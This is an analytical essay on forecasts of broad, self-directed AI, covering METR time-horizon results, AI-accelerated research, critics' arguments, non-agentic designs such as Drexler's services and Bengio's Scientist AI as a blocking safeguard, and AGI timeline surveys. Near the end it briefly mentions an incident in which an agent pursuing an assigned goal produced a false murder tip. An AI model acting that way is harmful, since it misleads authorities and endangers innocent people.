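An assistant that sends a reminder without asking shows a little initiative in one narrow area. A broad, self-directed system would find problems in many fields and choose which to work on. Some people who study AI progress expect AI to be able to replace whole teams of researchers in 2027, while others don't expect artificial general intelligence until about 2050. Most of their evidence comes from tasks that people assigned, so it tells us more about how wide a range of problems AI can solve than about whether it can find and choose them itself.

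The case that such a system is near has four steps:

1. AI systems complete longer tasks every year, in more fields, and increasingly help to build their successors.
2. As their abilities widen, they will gain the ones they still lack, such as judging which problems matter.
3. Developers can earn more from systems that need less direction, so they will give those systems more initiative.
4. Systems that find and solve many kinds of unassigned problem will therefore arrive within a few years.

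Step 1 has the most evidence behind it, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### What a time horizon measures

METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers pay skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run the model six times on each task and fit a curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the model's horizon, the curve is

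P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6. It should complete about 35% of 32-hour tasks and 80% of 3.2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long agents take. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault, than solving a thousand one-hour maths problems. Those problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

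*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

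In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from another news outlet, so they are less certain than METR's own.

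Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different starting points.

These results are little evidence of whether AI can find problems. People wrote every task in METR's main set, made it self-contained, and defined success so that a program could check it. In the office example, getting the missing approval on record might take a person ten minutes. A model with a ten-minute time horizon could write the message to the finance director, but even a model with a month-long horizon might never notice that the message was needed.

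METR also compares models with people who are new to the work. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. But people often notice unassigned problems because they know the workplace and remember, for example, that a certain director never puts anything in writing.

The tasks that METR added in November come closer to problem finding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test requires finding something worth measuring that nobody has measured, so the test-design result counts against step 2. How much it counts depends on how often METR's staff find one another's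 designs useful.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI use accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

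Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The cause is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

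Even if METR is right, its result is about the speed of research, which a company could double just by having people assign more work to faster assistants. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, according to OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, where they watch for trouble under a standing instruction, but only 25% of the time at writing software to run finished models. OpenAI also found that agents still struggle with research judgement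 and planning experiments.

Naam used such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. METR horizons estimated from general capability scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

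If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, AI would still reach the benchmark's horizons on real work, but about five doublings later, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' curves implied. That slow rise is compatible with the rapid gains on longer tasks if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

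Unrequested work needs that dependability more than assigned work does. Someone who assigns a task is waiting for the result and will probably look at it. If an agent starts a task that nobody knows about, nobody may check it.

### The case against nearness

The opposing case also starts from what AI does well:

1. AI does work reliably when its training covered the subject well and something can check the answers.
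2. Unassigned problems often arise in unfamiliar circumstances and come with no way to check a solution.
3. Current models learn little that lasts from the work they do.
4. So however well a system performs on assigned tasks, it may still do badly when it has to find its own.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in *ARC Prize 2025*, a report from the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, that AI reasoning depends on what a model already knows in a way that human reasoning does not. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours while solving one of their earlier puzzles, although its prompt contained only numbers. It had evidently learned the puzzle format in training. They concluded that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction.

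In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. By September, GPT-6 Astra was inferring the rules and goals of most of the unpublished games. Either knowledge of a particular domain matters less than they thought, or training on similar games had supplied it. Their claim that feedback is needed has held up better, since a player of those games finds out when it has completed a level.

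The most dramatic claim of 2026 also comes from a field with a huge literature and a mechanical way to check answers. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. Alpöge had prepared the proof with Claude. The original version ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks a week later, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet recognised the proof. If it is right, AI has helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

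Some people who expect AGI soon accept the step about learning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems. Suppose the finance director approves ten purchases by phone and four go unrecorded. A good employee would start checking the records after every call. An assistant whose model doesn't change with experience would need to write itself a note about the pattern and find the note at the right moment.

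### LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is about errors. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can't get back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

AI agents often succeed at tasks that last many hours and take far more than 10,000 tokens, because they notice their mistakes and fix them. The argument that accumulating errors make such tasks infeasible fails because it leaves out this correction. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and no mistake could be fixed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of staying correct and one of 10,000 tokens would have almost none.

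LeCun's other argument is stronger. He thinks that to act intelligently, a system needs a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can plan. He also thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn such a model from it. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games suggest that a language model can at least build a working model of a small, unfamiliar world. But the games were simple and deterministic, so they don't test whether it could do the same in a kitchen or a factory.

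Even if he is right about world models, this may not affect self-direction much. In the design he published in 2022, engineers build in a fixed module that determines what the machine treats as good or bad. The machine would work out its own subgoals, but its basic drives would still come from its designers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and poorly on other cases. In an early example, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. It then failed on odd numbers because none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place. He has long proposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems, such as programs and logic, that apply a rule the same way in every case.

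ARC-AGI-3 counts against a strong version of Marcus's claim, since its designers deliberately made the unpublished games unlike the public ones. His proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic parts has done better. A model that writes a game's rules as a program and plans with it is one such combination, and a model that proves theorems in Lean is another. Marcus can fairly say that some of AI's best results came from adding the symbolic parts he asked for, though his opponents can reply that language models now write those parts themselves.

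Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, said in 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. He complained that an agent can't remember what you teach it the way an employee can. He also thinks reinforcement learning wastes information, because one reward at the end of a long attempt strengthens every step, including the mistakes. And he learned from self-driving cars that each tenfold cut in failures, such as going from 90% reliability to 99%, takes about as much work as reaching 90% did.

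The arithmetic supports his concern about reliability. A job of 20 steps succeeds 12% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each has a 99% chance. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents still fall short of that on ordinary work. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a decade of slow improvement. Notes and summaries have also made up for some of the missing memory, as they did in ARC-AGI-3.

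### Does generality bring self-direction?

Step 2 of the argument that broad, self-directed problem-solving is near assumes that broader ability will lead to self-direction. This could happen if general models began to look for problems unprompted, or if their generality made it easy for people to build systems that do.

There is little sign that broad, self-directed problem-solving is near. The models that Kozachek and Srivastava left without a task could answer questions on a wide range of subjects, but in most runs they did not look for work, although newer models might be less idle.

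Self-directed problem-solving is already happening. In 2020, an assistant set to run every hour would have produced mostly nonsense, because no language model could have handled what it found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually worked on a real problem when Kozachek and Srivastava told it to look for one. This kind of self-direction therefore depends on a decision that a company could make in an afternoon, and steadily improving scores don't show when companies will make it.

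Judgement is harder to add. An assistant with a timer chooses its own work, but it may choose badly, and the evidence on how well models choose is mixed. In August, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project mentioned another group's preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in *research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's staff judged designs that had no answer key and found nothing they could use. Models may be learning taste quickly where outcomes are easy to check and slowly elsewhere, as we would expect from Chollet and colleagues' two conditions.

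The ability to work in any field also does little to give an AI system projects of its own, because the system still needs a standard for what is worth doing.

### Broad ability without a broad agent

Developers could also get much of the benefit of broad problem-solving without building a self-directed agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might translate contracts and another test software. Some services would develop new ones, so a company could request a service that didn't yet exist. The whole collection could then learn to do almost anything, even though no service had a goal beyond its current task.

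Drexler applied this to AI research too. Separate systems could propose designs, run tests and find bugs, so AI would improve faster without any single system improving itself. METR heard a roughly consistent account at Anthropic, where progress sped up while people mostly used the models as assistants.

Unassigned problems are hard for such an arrangement to handle because often no single service has all the relevant information. A calendar service would have a record of the meeting, a message service would have the director's approval, and a purchasing service would have the pending request. Each could do its job correctly and the order could still miss its deadline. The company could add a service to compare these records, but somebody would first have to think of doing so, or give the service an instruction broad enough to cover problems nobody had foreseen.

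In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of non-agentic system, called *Scientist AI*. It would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also act as a safeguard for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

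If the manager asked this system "What is likely to go wrong here by Friday?", it could reply that the order will probably miss its deadline because nobody has recorded the approval. The system would be finding problems without directing itself, because it would identify the problem and estimate its likelihood, but the manager would decide what to do. She would have to ask first, though, and a company that wants help with problems it hasn't thought of would soon set up a program to send the question every hour.

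The writer Gwern Branwen made the main argument against such proposals in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will beat systems that only give advice, partly because customers want the work done and a person who has to approve every step slows it down. Agents can also be more intelligent, because they choose what to look up, which experiment to run and what to think about next, and the hardest problems require thousands of such choices. Spending at OpenAI suggests that the commercial pressure is real. TechRadar reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and the heaviest users around ten times as much.

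This is a good argument for letting systems decide how to pursue a goal, but a weaker one for letting them choose the goal. A company gains if its assistant decides how to chase an order, and may gain if the assistant decides which orders need chasing, but it gains nothing if the assistant drops the orders to work on unrelated problems. Competition should therefore push developers towards agents with very broad standing instructions and away from agents with their own projects. Incidents like the false murder tip give developers a reason to restrict even how agents pursue assigned goals. Anthropic responded to that one by cutting live web access for internal evaluations.

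Neither proposal prevents people from building agents. Anyone with a good enough question-answering system could ask which action is most likely to get the order delivered, have a program carry out the answer, and repeat. Whether the system stays non-agentic depends on what its users connect it to.

### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters differ widely on dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it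 in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a well-known scenario called *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its August model included a simple calculation based on *uplift*, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers:

u − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(m/d)

Here u₀ is the uplift today, m is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimated that uplift was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would correspond to an uplift of 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group had come to prefer this method to time horizons, partly because it wasn't clear that an AI with any finite horizon could replace a company's programmers.

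Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

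The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the report implied. They mostly concluded that their model was wrong rather than that the evidence was misleading, although Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the finding should not have surprised people, because staff at the companies had been saying the same for months.

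Others have revised their forecasts in the same direction. Hassabis said in October that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, whereas in December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. Inc. Russia reports that in November his colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report did not define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction right.

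| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms very good professionals on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, same survey | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
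| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | AGI | 65% chance by 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues disagree with the survey's experts about how fast AI will progress, and different definitions can't explain the gap of more than 20 years. Lifland and colleagues think AI might be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding a standard as the survey's definition.

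Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. The survey's participants expected the best 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, but METR recorded one of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But people who correctly predicted rising scores may have no special insight into AI's judgement, which is harder to score.

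None of these forecasts is directly about unassigned problems. The main AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, requires a system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on set examinations and programming problems, all of which are assigned tasks. The survey's definition covers unassigned problems only indirectly, because noticing trouble is part of many jobs. A system could meet the 90% threshold and still be poor at noticing trouble.

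The superhuman AI researcher comes closest to broad, self-directed problem-solving. A company that dismissed its human researchers would need AI that could choose good research questions, including ones that nobody there had thought of. That AI would find problems it was not assigned, but only in one field and under a standing instruction to build better AI. A more direct forecasting question might be when an AI that can read a company's records, and is told only to look out for trouble, will find more problems worth fixing than an experienced employee does, without raising more false alarms.
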